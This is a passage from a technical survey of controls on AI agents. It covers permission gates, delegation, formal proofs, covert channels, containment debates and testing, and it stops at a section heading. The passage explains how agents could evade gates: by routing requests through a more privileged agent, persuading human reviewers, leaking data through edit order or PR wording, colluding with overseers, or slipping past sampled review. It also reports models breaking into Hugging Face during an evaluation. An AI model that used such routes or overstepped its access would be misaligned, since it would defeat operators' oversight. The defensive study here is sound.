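A gate can check every agent's requests correctly and still let one agent get a forbidden result by asking another. Suppose the company that uses the repair agent also has a release agent, which is allowed to merge pull requests and deploy the result. The repair agent is not allowed to merge. But if it tells the release agent that its change is ready and the release agent merges it, the gate allows the merge because the request came from an agent with permission.

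### The confused deputy

This is a case of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in a 1988 article. Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to its own folder, which held its usage statistics and the system's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the output destroyed the billing records.

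The operating system applied its rules correctly. It checked the compiler's permissions, but the compiler had no way to indicate that it was writing on the user's behalf. Tallam (2026) writes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that the program confuses the authority to act with the choice of what to act on. A capability token keeps the two together. If the compiler had required a token for the output file instead of a name, the user could not have supplied one for the billing file.

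Like the compiler, the release agent uses its own permissions on behalf of an agent that lacks them. The repair agent could cause this unintentionally by passing on a sentence planted in a bug report. Tallam notes that existing policy engines usually keep only one member of such a chain, typically the latest caller, and so discard the information that would reveal the problem.

Tokens alone help the release agent less than they would have helped the compiler, because the agent already holds a token for merging and decides when to use it based on the text it reads. The system therefore has to limit each action according to where the request came from, by tracking either the chain of delegation or everyone who influenced the action.

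### Attenuation

Attenuation means that an agent can pass on only permissions it has, so each delegated set is a subset of the one before. In Tallam's model, an agent's effective permissions are the intersection of all the sets along its chain, leaving out any that have expired. Suppose a developer delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent:

| Step | Permissions granted or requested | Effective permissions |
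|---|---|---|
| Developer | read, write to branch, open pull request, merge, deploy | all five |
| Planner | read, write to branch, open pull request | read, write to branch, open pull request |
| Executor | read, write to branch, deploy | read, write to branch |

The executor cannot deploy, even though the developer at the top of the chain can, because the planner never received that permission. An attacker who took over the executor would gain only the two permissions in the last row. Tallam regards macaroons as the closest ancestor of this model. A macaroon is a digital credential that lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

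*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for an operating system for agents that applies attenuation whenever one agent starts another. The kernel creates a child agent only if its permissions stay within its parent's. It also limits the length of the chain of parents and children, and makes the child's permissions expire no later than the parent's. Cancelling an agent's identity also cancels the identities of all the agents below it.

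*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a working kernel that applies attenuation to budgets as well. An agent can pass on only the targets, actions and budget that remain in its own grant. At PunkGo's standard rates, each change uses 15 units, so an agent that starts with 100 units and makes four changes has 40 left to pass on, enough for two more changes. This rule caps total use only if the kernel also deducts the amount passed on from the first agent's budget. PunkGo lets only people create agents, which is stricter than AgentKernel.

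In tests of Tallam's policy engine, attenuation gave the correct result in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.

Attenuation's main weakness is that it narrows permissions only when one agent delegates to another. A stranger whose web page steers the executor is outside the chain of delegation, so the stranger can use whatever permissions the executor has left. The release agent got its permission to merge from an administrator, not the repair agent, so attenuation would block the merge only if the system treated the repair agent's message as a delegation and narrowed the release agent's permissions while the release agent handled it.

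### Counting everyone who influenced an action

*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposes a rule that also covers strangers. It allows an action only if every principal that influenced the action has permission to take it. These permissions come from the organisation's existing access-control system. When a document influences an action, its recorded authors count as principals.

In the Conflux example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Both influence the update, so both need permission to make it. If an outsider's document has also influenced the agent, Conflux blocks the update unless the outsider has permission too. The gate doesn't have to detect that the document is an attack. Conflux lets untrusted text influence which steps the agent takes but reduces the agent's permissions as a result, whereas CaMeL prevents that influence.

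If X is the set of principals that influenced an action, and P(u) is the set of actions that principal u may take, then

allowed(X) = the intersection of P(u) for every u in X.

Adding a principal to X can only keep this set the same or shrink it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt say that an action escalates privilege if at least one principal that influenced it lacks permission for it. They prove that an action does not escalate privilege if five conditions hold:

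1. Every action with an outside effect passes through the gate. It runs only if the gate allows it and separate checks on reading, visibility, consent and arguments also allow it.
2. The records include every input that influenced the model's proposal or the action, and the principal who supplied it. This covers anything that affected the choice of tool, recipient or next step, and any relay that controlled which messages reached the model. A document made from other documents keeps all their authors.
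3. The running software applies the intersection rule correctly.
4. Just before the action, the gate confirms that it is the approved action and that current policy still allows it. The policy cannot change between this check and the action without making the action fail.
5. The list of influencing principals is not empty and contains no unknown author.

The proof follows a run step by step. Each time the agent reads something, everyone who wrote it joins the list, and no later step removes them. So when the agent attempts an action, the list contains everyone who influenced that action, and the gate checks each of them.

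The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call the most contestable. If Ava pastes a stranger's text into a new document and the records name only Ava, the stranger is missing from the list. A complete record also has to include people who influenced the model by withholding something. An attacker who controls a relay can do this by choosing which genuine messages get through, but the records name only the people who wrote those messages.

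Even when all five conditions hold, the theorem applies only to kinds of action, so a permitted payment may still go to the wrong recipient. It does not cover messages, which Conflux handles with separate checks on visibility and consent. It also does not model agents that collude or delegate to each other, so it does not yet cover the delegation chains that attenuation is meant to control. The running version of Conflux has delegation switched off.

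### The evidence for Conflux

The most informative test used 351 abstract cases, and no language model, to compare three ways of recording influence. The task could be completed safely in 208 of the cases, and 48 of the 351 contained a violation that a lax rule would allow.

| Who counts as an influence | Average number of principals | Safe tasks allowed, of 208 | Violations allowed, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
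| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 208 | 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 173 | 0 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 3.08 | 208 | 0 |

Checking only the requester, as many systems do, allowed every violation. Using cautious records blocked them all but also refused 35 safe tasks, or 17 per cent. Only exact records avoided both problems, and these were supplied in the test. The test therefore shows how much exact records help, but not whether a real system could keep them.

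The other tests add little. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, but the agents only read data, so those runs could not show whether Conflux blocks harmful changes. A separate program searched for violations and found none in five small abstract models, each with 30 or 58 states. In 12 larger environments, the number of possible runs grew so fast that a full count finished in only three. Another check used logical solvers on a model with one principal and one permission, so it could not test how several principals' permissions combine.

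### When the intersection is empty

The intersection rule can leave an agent unable to do anything. Suppose a finance manager may approve payments and an engineer may merge code, but neither may do the other's job. An agent reads a note from each of them and then has to approve a payment and merge a change. Its permissions are

{approve payment} ∩ {merge} = ∅,

so Conflux refuses both actions, although each of the two people could do their part alone.

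Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order in which the agent reads things. The agent could read the finance manager's note, approve the payment, and only then read the engineer's note and merge. This allows the payment, but under their rule the merge should still fail, because the finance manager's note has already influenced the run. The agent would have to merge in a separate run in which it hasn't read that note, like the isolated branches they also describe. If a single action needs both notes, neither reordering the reading nor separating the runs will help.

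A more basic difficulty is that the rule treats permission to influence an action the same as permission to take it. A company wants customers' bug reports to influence repairs, but it does not want to give customers write access to the code. Applied strictly, the rule would stop a repair agent that has read a customer's bug report from editing `src/login.py`. Existing access-control systems record who may do something, but usually not who may suggest it. Conflux therefore suits actions such as payments and deployments, where outsiders should have no say, much better than it suits drafting work that someone will review.

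### Permissions that are harmless apart

Agents with narrow permissions can still be dangerous together. Suppose one agent can read customer records and write to a shared work queue, while another can read the queue and send email outside the company. Together they can leak the records, though neither could alone. Attenuation keeps each agent's permissions small, but agents can still combine them by passing information to each other. Approvals can combine in the same way, since an agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access.

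*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a method for finding such combinations before the agents run. Least privilege limits what each agent may access directly, while "least autonomy" also limits what an agent might cause through other agents it can influence.

The method starts with a tree of the organisation. For example, the whole company could be at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, its departments at depth 2 and individual resources below them. The distance between two actions on different resources is

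distance = 2^−(2D + 1) × sensitivity factor.

D is the depth of the two resources' lowest common ancestor, the smallest unit that contains both. The sensitivity factor ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive, and the more sensitive of the two determines it.

| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance at factor 1 | Distance at factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
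| Division | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Department | 2 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the method catches every pair of actions that spans two divisions. For resources in two departments of the same division, it catches the most sensitive pair, which scores 0.25, but not the ordinary pair, which scores 0.125. It catches nothing within a single department. Each level of depth divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can only double it, so a sensitive pair never scores higher than an ordinary pair whose common ancestor is one level higher.

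Next, Parisel draws an influence graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The agents must have a direct channel, or the first must be able to write to something the second can read. The largest distance between their actions must also reach the threshold. When the agents connect through a shared resource, this distance is measured only between the first agent's writes and the second agent's reads. An agent's effective autonomy is its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

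A design has to pass three tests. No two actions within an agent's effective autonomy may be further apart than a second limit. The company must have explicitly allowed every arrow. Finally, connected agents must not be able to combine an approval with the access it unlocks, or bring together areas that the policy keeps separate.

In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests a release and puts its evidence in a shared queue. Another reads it and decides whether to approve the release. Both stay within their individual limits, but the method flags them because the requester can influence the agent that approves its access. Their distance is 1.75 × 0.125 = 0.21875, exactly the example's threshold.

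But that distance comes from the requester's permission to write a market-risk report in Finance and the approver's permission to read a deployment policy in Engineering, not from the queue. If the approver lost permission to read the policy, the largest distance would fall to about 0.055 and the warning would disappear, even though the requester could still mislead the approver through the same queue. The method can therefore miss manipulation inside one department, where agents may work together most closely.

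Parisel presents the method as a design-time screen, so it does not block anything while agents run. It also ignores the order of actions and assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting the same file. Parisel reports no field test, and the only example is an invented company, so it is unclear how many warnings would be useful or how a company should choose its threshold. The method is most useful for listing which agents can influence which others, since many companies may never have made such a list.

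### Agents from different organisations

All these checks depend on knowing which agent made a request and whom it works for. Within one company, an administrator can issue identities. According to Zou and colleagues, most agent frameworks rely on a name the agent declares or a key it holds, so anyone who takes over the agent also gets its identity. This is a bigger problem between companies, where neither side controls the other's agents.

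In AgentKernel, a central registry signs an identity card for each agent. The card ties the agent to its developer, its code, the organisation that operates it and the setting it runs in. A local kernel keeps the private key that proves the card belongs to the agent, and the agent never receives the key. When agents from two organisations meet, the kernel verifies both cards and uses fresh random numbers so that nobody can replay an old exchange. It then issues a session token that expires when either agent stops.

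A valid card identifies who is responsible for an agent but doesn't show that the agent's request is sensible or that nobody has manipulated the agent. The registry is a single point of failure, since anyone who obtained its signing key could forge any identity. Zou and colleagues leave open how two organisations should resolve conflicts between their policies.

Another difficulty is that the session token covers at most the permissions that both agents have. If a customer's agent can only pay invoices and a supplier's agent can only ship goods, the intersection is again empty. Companies usually trade because each can do something the other cannot. The two agents could instead keep their own permissions and treat each other's messages as requests from outsiders, but then each would again be a possible confused deputy.

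### Whether stronger enforcement allows more delegation

Zou and colleagues argue more broadly that when agents cannot bypass the gates, people can safely delegate more abilities as enforcement gets stronger. An operator no longer has to predict whether an agent will behave well with a powerful tool, only to know whether the system can keep the agent within the permitted use of that tool. That question is easier to answer because it depends on the gate rather than the model.

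This argument is convincing for harm that comes from exceeding a permission. If a new gate blocks everything the old one blocked and more, every delegation that was safe before is still safe, and some others become safe. Approval requests dropped after Anthropic gave its coding agent a sandbox, which fits the first half of the argument. The drop shows that people delegated more, but not that the extra delegation was safe.

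The claim fails when an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. For example, stricter enforcement of the same permissions would not stop the repair agent from removing a password check from a file it is allowed to edit. For such tasks, how much people can safely delegate still depends on the agent's reliability or on someone reviewing its work.

AgentKernel's own rule for combining skills also weakens the claim. When a task needs several skills, the kernel grants only the permissions that all of them share. If the rule is taken literally, a task that combines a skill for reading files with a skill for sending email could do neither. Enforcing it strictly would be safe but would reduce what the agent can do.

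It is also hard to tell when enforcement has become stronger overall. The argument assumes that agents cannot bypass the kernel, and Zou and colleagues leave it to whoever installs the system to ensure this. They concede that the trusted computing base is large and includes classifiers built on language models, whose resistance to attack nobody has yet measured for this use. Adding such a classifier may fix one weakness and introduce another. Zou and colleagues have not formally verified the security properties they list, and they support the claim with an argument about the design rather than measurements.

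Even a real improvement can increase the total risk if people respond by delegating much more. Suppose a better gate lowers the chance of a serious failure from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent a year. If the operator then gives the agent permissions that could cause 100 units of damage instead of 10, the expected loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 units a year.

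## What can and cannot be proved about such controls

An operator who delegates more because the gates have improved needs a reason to trust them. The strongest reason would be a proof, for example that no sequence of requests can give the repair agent the right to merge. A proof would cover every sequence, including those nobody thought to test.

Any such theorem is about a model, a simplified mathematical description of the system. In *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop distinguishes "safe" from "secure", which people often use interchangeably. A model is safe if it can never reach a state in which an unwanted transfer of rights or information happens. A real system is secure only if its model is safe and its software implements that model correctly. Bishop notes that proofs of safety are far more common because correct implementation is hard to demonstrate.

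### Whether a right can ever leak

Lampson's access matrix records who has which rights now. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked what the matrix could turn into later. In their model, a system has a fixed list of commands that change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, the command carries out a series of basic operations, which can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a party or an object. A command for sharing a file might be:

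```
command grant_read(owner, friend, file)
  if "own" is in cell (owner, file)
  then enter "read" into cell (friend, file)
```

A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it in a cell of the access matrix that did not contain it. Many leaks are intended, such as sharing a file, so an analyst must first set aside the parties who are trusted to grant the right properly. Harrison and colleagues suggested deleting those parties from the matrix, but this can hide a leak in which an untrusted party uses a trusted one as an intermediary. Li and Tripunitara, who point out this problem in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, keep the trusted parties in the matrix and assume only that those parties start no changes themselves.

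Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every system and starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. They did so by building a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

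In the construction, each tape cell becomes a party, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that this party has over itself. Suppose the tape contains W, X and Y, and the machine is in state q and reading the second cell:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | |
| s2 | | X, q | own |
| s3 | | | Y, end |

The "own" entries put the cells in order, and "end" marks the last one. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For the rule "in state q, on symbol X, write Z, move left and switch to state p", the command checks that s2 has q and X over itself and that s1 owns s2. It then replaces X with Z, deletes q and adds p to s1's rights over itself. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new party. The matrix copies the machine step by step, so the right that stands for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that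 always detected leaks could therefore also determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do for all machines.

The rights in this construction serve as computer memory and have little to do with access, so the difficulty might arise only in contrived systems. Harrison and colleagues showed that for one fixed set of commands, no procedure works on every starting matrix, so even a procedure tailored to a single system may not exist.

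### Systems that have an answer

The question becomes decidable if each command performs only one operation. A command then cannot create an object and grant a right over it at the same time, so an attacker gains almost nothing by creating more than one object, and the shortest route to a leak has a limited length. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the original proof wrongly ignored deletions, but they repaired it. The restriction is too severe for agents, because an agent that creates a file and becomes its owner uses two operations in one command.

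Banning the creation of new parties and objects also makes the question decidable, since the matrix then has only finitely many possible contents. But a matrix with three parties, six objects and six kinds of right has 18 cells and

2^(18 × 6) = 2^108

possible contents, about 3 × 10³². Harrison and colleagues showed that the hardest cases without creation probably take exponential time.

A small difference between systems can determine whether leaks are decidable. Bishop describes a later result about systems that never delete anything. Even without deletion, leaks are undecidable if each command may test for two rights, but they are decidable if each command may test for only one.

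The take-grant model avoids the problem by fixing the commands in advance. Jones, Lipton and Snyder wrote in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (1976) that protection systems called "secure" had been compromised within hours, partly because simple operations can interact in very complex ways. In their model, the system is a graph with arrows from each party to the things it has rights over. A party with the "take" right over another can take any right the other has, and a party with the "grant" right can give the other any right of its own. Parties can also create new parties and objects, and give up rights.

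A program can check whether a party could ever obtain a right by looking for a suitable chain of "take" and "grant" arrows between that party and someone who has the right. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even though parties can create as many objects as they like. If two parties cooperate, rights can also travel against the direction of an arrow. A supervising agent that can take rights from a worker could therefore also pass its own rights to that worker if the two colluded.

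Li and Tripunitara showed that it is also decidable whether rights can leak in a scheme close to Lampson's own, with ownership, control and the copy flag. They wanted to dispel the "myth" that leaks are undecidable whenever owners may share as they please. Their procedure takes time proportional to the cube of the input's size, which is practical for many systems.

### A proof about the repair agent

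Tripunitara and Li give a tiny example with one user and one file. Only someone who already has the right to read the file can pass it on, and nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it. Similar reasoning works for the repair agent. Suppose the matrix is:

| | Repository |
|---|---|
| Repair agent | read, open pull request |
| Maintainer | owner, merge |

Only two commands add rights:

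1. Any party may create a new file and become its owner.
2. The owner of an object may give any party any right over it except ownership.

Assume that the maintainer starts no changes. The agent can get "merge" only if the repository's owner uses the second command. The first command gives ownership only of new files, and the second never gives ownership. The maintainer therefore stays the repository's only owner, and the agent never gets "merge", however many files it creates. This short proof covers infinitely many sequences of commands.

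Now suppose someone adds a third command for convenience. It lets anyone who can open a pull request name a reviewer, and it gives that reviewer "merge". The agent can name itself, so the right leaks in one step. The proof relied on the rules about who may grant rights, so someone has to redo it whenever those rules change.

### What a gate can enforce while the agent runs

Analysis of the matrix takes place before the agent starts, while a gate has to act during the run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets two conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, and every violation must occur at an identifiable moment, after which nothing the program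 does can undo it.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. For the repair agent, the rule could be "no network messages after reading the secrets store". The monitor only has to record whether the agent has read the store.

The rule "the agent eventually repairs the test" does not meet the second condition. However long the test has been broken, the agent might still repair it later, so the rule is never definitely broken. A deadline would change that, but when it passed, the monitor could only stop the agent, which would leave the test broken. This kind of gate can keep an agent from doing forbidden things but can't make it finish its work.

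The rule "the pull request reveals nothing about the secrets" fails the first condition. An agent could choose the innocent-looking title "Fix login" because the password starts with F. Detecting this would require comparing the run with another in which only the password was different, but the monitor observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all output once the agent has read a secret, but this also blocks harmless output. Systems that label data, such as FIDES, have a similar drawback.

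Schneider's limits apply only to monitors that can do nothing more than watch a program and stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress or insert actions. A check that examines the whole plan before the agent runs, like the one by Nikolaou and colleagues, can cover paths the agent never takes. None of these mechanisms closes the semantic gap, because each can apply a rule only to events whose meaning it can determine.

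### Confinement and hidden channels

Lampson described the problem of leaked secrets in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that its owner can read, or encode it in a legitimate output, such as the amount on the bill for its services. It could also use what Lampson called a covert channel, something never meant to carry information. For example, the program could vary how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown.

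Bishop's version of the take-grant model partly covers this problem. It includes rules for how information can move without a transfer of access rights, as when one agent copies customer records into a queue that another can read. Bishop states exact conditions for such flows, but they cover only reading and writing that the graph records, not information conveyed through timing.

Access rules can stop the program from writing to a forbidden file, and a fixed price removes the information from the bill. Covert channels are harder to close. An operator can give each program a fixed share of the machine, delay its output or add noise, but these measures usually slow the leak without stopping it. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. At one bit per minute, it takes more than four hours, so a sandbox that exists for ten minutes would leak only ten bits, which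 can be good enough.

Proving that no covert channel exists requires a complete list of everything one program can affect and another can observe, including the temporary memory inside the processor. In 2018, researchers disclosed flaws in widely used processors: work that a processor starts and then discards can leave detectable traces. A proof that assumed otherwise would still have been mathematically valid, but it would not have described the machines people were using.

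Many of an agent's permitted choices could carry information. Ten files can be edited in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone can carry more than 21 bits. The wording of a pull request description can carry far more. A gate could sort the edits and require a standard form for the description, but that would leave less room to explain an unusual repair.

An agent can also get around its controls through the people who act on its output. The proof about the repair agent assumed that the maintainer starts no changes. If the agent persuades the maintainer to grant it "merge", that assumption is false, even though every command was used according to the rules. The agent could also persuade the maintainer to merge a harmful change, which requires no new right. Nobody has a model of a human reviewer precise enough to prove that the reviewer will refuse. In *Controlling the options AIs can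 pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore includes people in the environment that developers have to secure. His list includes cybersecurity, resistance to persuasion by AI, and good security habits among the people who work with the system.

### Proofs about working software

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls access with capability tokens. Klein and colleagues published the first version in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), proving that about 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires, for every possible input. A computer checked each step. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including the time spent on tools. Anderson's third requirement, that a monitor be small enough to verify, can therefore be met, though it takes a lot of work.

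Researchers later proved that seL4 prevents a program from changing anything its tokens do not let it change, and from reading anything it is not allowed to read. They also proved for some processors that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so on those processors the result does not depend on the compiler being correct. seL4's permission model is related to take-grant.

These proofs still assume that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of code written directly for the processor behave as described. They also assume that devices able to write to memory on their own are controlled, and that someone hands out the initial tokens correctly, because the kernel will enforce even a bad set of permissions. The proof about reading does not cover timing channels. A gate for agents could run on seL4 and be strongly protected from the agent's code, but seL4 does not represent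 things like pull requests, so the gate's own software and policy would need separate proofs.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* includes a machine-checked proof for a gate designed for agents. It covers one property, refusal on error, in both a mathematical model and the actual code. ARYA used an SMT solver, the kind of program Progent uses to compare policies, to prove that a correctly configured gate in the model never allows an action when its connection to the kernel has failed. A second tool checked a function in the code for every possible input.

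That function is a circuit breaker in the software that contacts the kernel. It takes one of three states and two yes-or-no values, so it has only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible inputs. After repeated failures, it refuses all calls until a waiting period ends. It then permits one trial call and refuses others while that trial is under way. A "permit" here seems to mean only that the software may contact the kernel, which must still decide whether to authorise the action.

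The two answers come from a clock and a lock outside the proof. The designers acknowledge an open question here, which is whether the breaker still has accurate information about the kernel when the system is overloaded. The other properties that an operator would want rest on different kinds of support:

| Property | Support |
|---|---|
| The breaker refuses calls during the waiting period | Proof for all inputs |
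| The kernel rejects forged authorisations | Tests |
| The kernel applies its policy correctly | Tests |
| The policy allows only what the operator intends | Human judgement |
| No other path leads to a consequential action | Installation, build checks and monitoring |

A proof that the system refuses on error is useful, because many systems let actions through when a check hits an error. But if the policy permits merging, the proved function works correctly and the repair agent still merges. The proof doesn't help either if the agent has a second route to the repository. The designers acknowledge that their proof is partial and want to extend it. They are less careful when they contrast training, whose results people can only measure, with this kind of control, which they describe as "bounded by what we can prove", because most of their own system depends on tests and on how someone installs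 it. The Conflux theorem is also conditional, since its guarantee requires complete records of who influenced each action.

### Whether containment is undecidable

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues use the limits of computation to argue that such controls must fail against a sufficiently able AI. They consider a procedure that takes any program and its input, determines whether running it would harm people, and stops it if so. They prove that no such procedure can exist. For any program T, one can build a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T finishes. Because no procedure can decide for every T whether it finishes, none can decide for every program whether it is harmful.

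The mathematics is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. T could be a few lines of code that search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this search would ever end, so nobody can predict whether a program that runs it and then deletes a folder will ever delete the folder. The same reasoning shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it ever deletes a file, but operating systems still protect files.

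A gate can block a deletion without predicting whether the program will attempt it. It can let the program search indefinitely and refuse the deletion if the program requests it. This works for any harm that appears as a recognisable request, which is essentially Schneider's condition that a violation must occur at an identifiable moment.

Designers can also choose what to build. Harrison and colleagues made this point by comparing their theorem with one about grammars for programming languages. No procedure can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but a person can write a particular grammar and prove it unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because it only means they must work on restricted or individual cases. Likewise, the designer of a gate needs one design with a proof and can refuse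 to run anything else.

This reply refutes the claim that containment is mathematically impossible, but it doesn't show that a useful contained superintelligence is possible. A program with no outputs, for example, is easy to contain but useless. The designer must also define what the system must not do. "The agent never receives the right to merge" is precise enough for a proof, but "the agent never harms people" is not, especially if the harm results from people following its advice. Alfonseca and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming an action that everyone would recognise as harmful.

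### Limits against a far more able system

Carlsmith worries that a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at all intellectual tasks, might use strategies people could not foresee or recognise in time. This is the usual objection to option control, and it does not depend on undecidability.

Carlsmith accepts that reliably limiting a superintelligent agent would probably take work of superhuman quality, both to find weak points beforehand and to recognise an attack. But he doesn't think this work has to come from another superintelligent agent, which might cooperate with the first against the people relying on them. The work could come from many weaker or more specialised systems, some of them not agents at all, combined with human work. Even a slow and expensive source would be valuable if people could trust it.

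Carlsmith is much more pessimistic about using AI systems that might themselves be working against their developers to oversee other AI systems, and calls relying on their help "extremely dicey". Developers could restrict communication between the overseer and the system it oversees, or plant fake attacks to see whether the overseer reports them. But a superintelligence may also have superhuman ways to collude, so developers would face the same control problem with the overseer.

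Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted system search for a proof that a gate is correct and then check the result with a small, well-understood program. An invalid proof would fail the check, whatever the system's motives. People would still have to choose the theorem and judge its assumptions, and a very able system could help them prove a true theorem that doesn't cover the one channel it plans to use to get around the gate.

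Carlsmith also raises the concern that oversight may take too many resources to apply to every action, which affects some of the gates in earlier sections more than others. If a reviewer checks one action in 1,000 at random and an agent needs five harmful actions to escape, the chance that the reviewer checks none of the five is 0.999⁵, or 99.5 per cent. A gate made of ordinary code can check all five with very little computation, but its rules may permit each one, and the harm may be visible only to someone who understands their combined effect.

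Carlsmith is more hopeful about weaker systems. If people can recognise every dangerous strategy a system is capable of, superhuman strategies are no longer the central problem, although oversight can still be too slow or too expensive. He recommends using restrictions mainly on such systems and having them help with research on how to give AI safe motives. Abilities are uneven, though, so a system about as able as a person overall may already be superhuman at finding flaws in software. He argues that developers should have a mature science of shaping motives by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, and should distrust any plan that depends on restrictions alone. Restrictions could still be worth having at that stage, because a system has less reason to try a dangerous strategy if it expects the attempt to be difficult.

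## Testing the controls and judging whether to rely on them

Proofs cover only a few properties of a gate, so operators need tests and judgement to decide whether to rely on the rest. The operator of the repair agent has to examine the whole installation, including the build server, the other agents and the people who approve requests.

### Every path to an effect

It is better to start from harmful effects than from the gates, because a list of gates leaves out any path that has no gate. Suppose the effect is that the repair agent's code reaches customers without permission. Working backwards, the operator might find these paths:

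- The build server holds the deployment keys and runs whatever arrives on any branch.
- The release agent merges and deploys a change after a message from the repair agent.
- The maintainer merges the change because the description looks convincing.
- Someone widens the policy, or the agent finds a way to edit it.

The operator then notes which check covers each path and who is responsible for that check's rules. Often, nobody is listed as responsible. In AI companies' public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found four well-described controls on coding agents, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but no named author for the rules those controls enforce. When nobody is responsible for the rules, nobody notices how far many small changes have loosened them, because code reviewers judge one change at a time.

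### Deriving unsafe conditions

Harm can also occur when every part works as designed. Aviation and other industries look for such cases with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Carlucci and colleagues applied to a typical AI company's coding agent. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody would accept and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
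2. Draw who controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Look for reasons why each of these might happen.

A command to halt a repair agent might come too late, after the build server has started a deployment, because the person in charge assumed that another team was handling the problem. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 such scenarios and grouped them into about 30. Many are about people, such as a supervisor who stops checking because the agent has a good record, or an employee who would suffer personally for stopping the work.

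Each hazard also yields constraints on the design. One in the study is that safeguards must always match the model's actual abilities. If they fall behind, the company has to notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model to work the safeguards still cover. Another is that oversight must detect and stop a dangerous action before the agent can complete it. If it can't, the company has to slow the agent down or hold back its output.

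The speed constraint is little burden for the repair agent. If the monitor needs 30 minutes to report, the code-hosting site can block merging for the first 45 minutes of each pull request. The ability constraint is much harder to apply, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a sandbox with a model's skill at finding flaws in it.

These hazards are only candidates, and someone inside a company would have to confirm them. Carlucci and colleagues also say that other analysts would plausibly find a different set.

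### Blocked tasks and broken parts

Every path on the operator's list needs at least one permitted request that should succeed and one forbidden request that should fail. Some tests also have to block the agent's task, because an agent that can finish its task easily has little reason to try to get past a gate.

The evidence for this comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. For the repair agent, a tester could put the fault in a repository that the agent may not change. The gate should keep refusing as long as the agent keeps trying, and the agent should eventually stop or ask for help.

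Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises outside evaluators to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents given impossible tasks tend to stray out of bounds. That is good advice for measuring a model's abilities, but a test of the controls needs some impossible tasks to see whether the controls stop an agent that strays. Those tasks should run inside a second sandbox.

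*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests tests for approvals that a user has saved with "always allow". In every mode, the tester tries to write to the file of saved approvals with every file tool and from the sandboxed shell, and all attempts should fail. The tester also saves an approval for one exact command, changes one character of the command and checks that the system requires a new approval.

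Tests also need to cover broken parts. When He and Yu's broker can't reach the service that lists cancelled approvals, it refuses the request, and a tester can confirm this by disconnecting the service. One such test may not be enough, because a gate can respond to the same failure differently in different modes. *Metis* (2026) describes a gate with five modes. In the mode that skips most approvals, if the optional classifier hits an error, the gate still allows any action that has passed the fixed checks. This behavior is documented, but someone who tested only the default mode would not see it. With five modes and four parts that can fail, there are 20 combinations to test.

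### Counting both kinds of error

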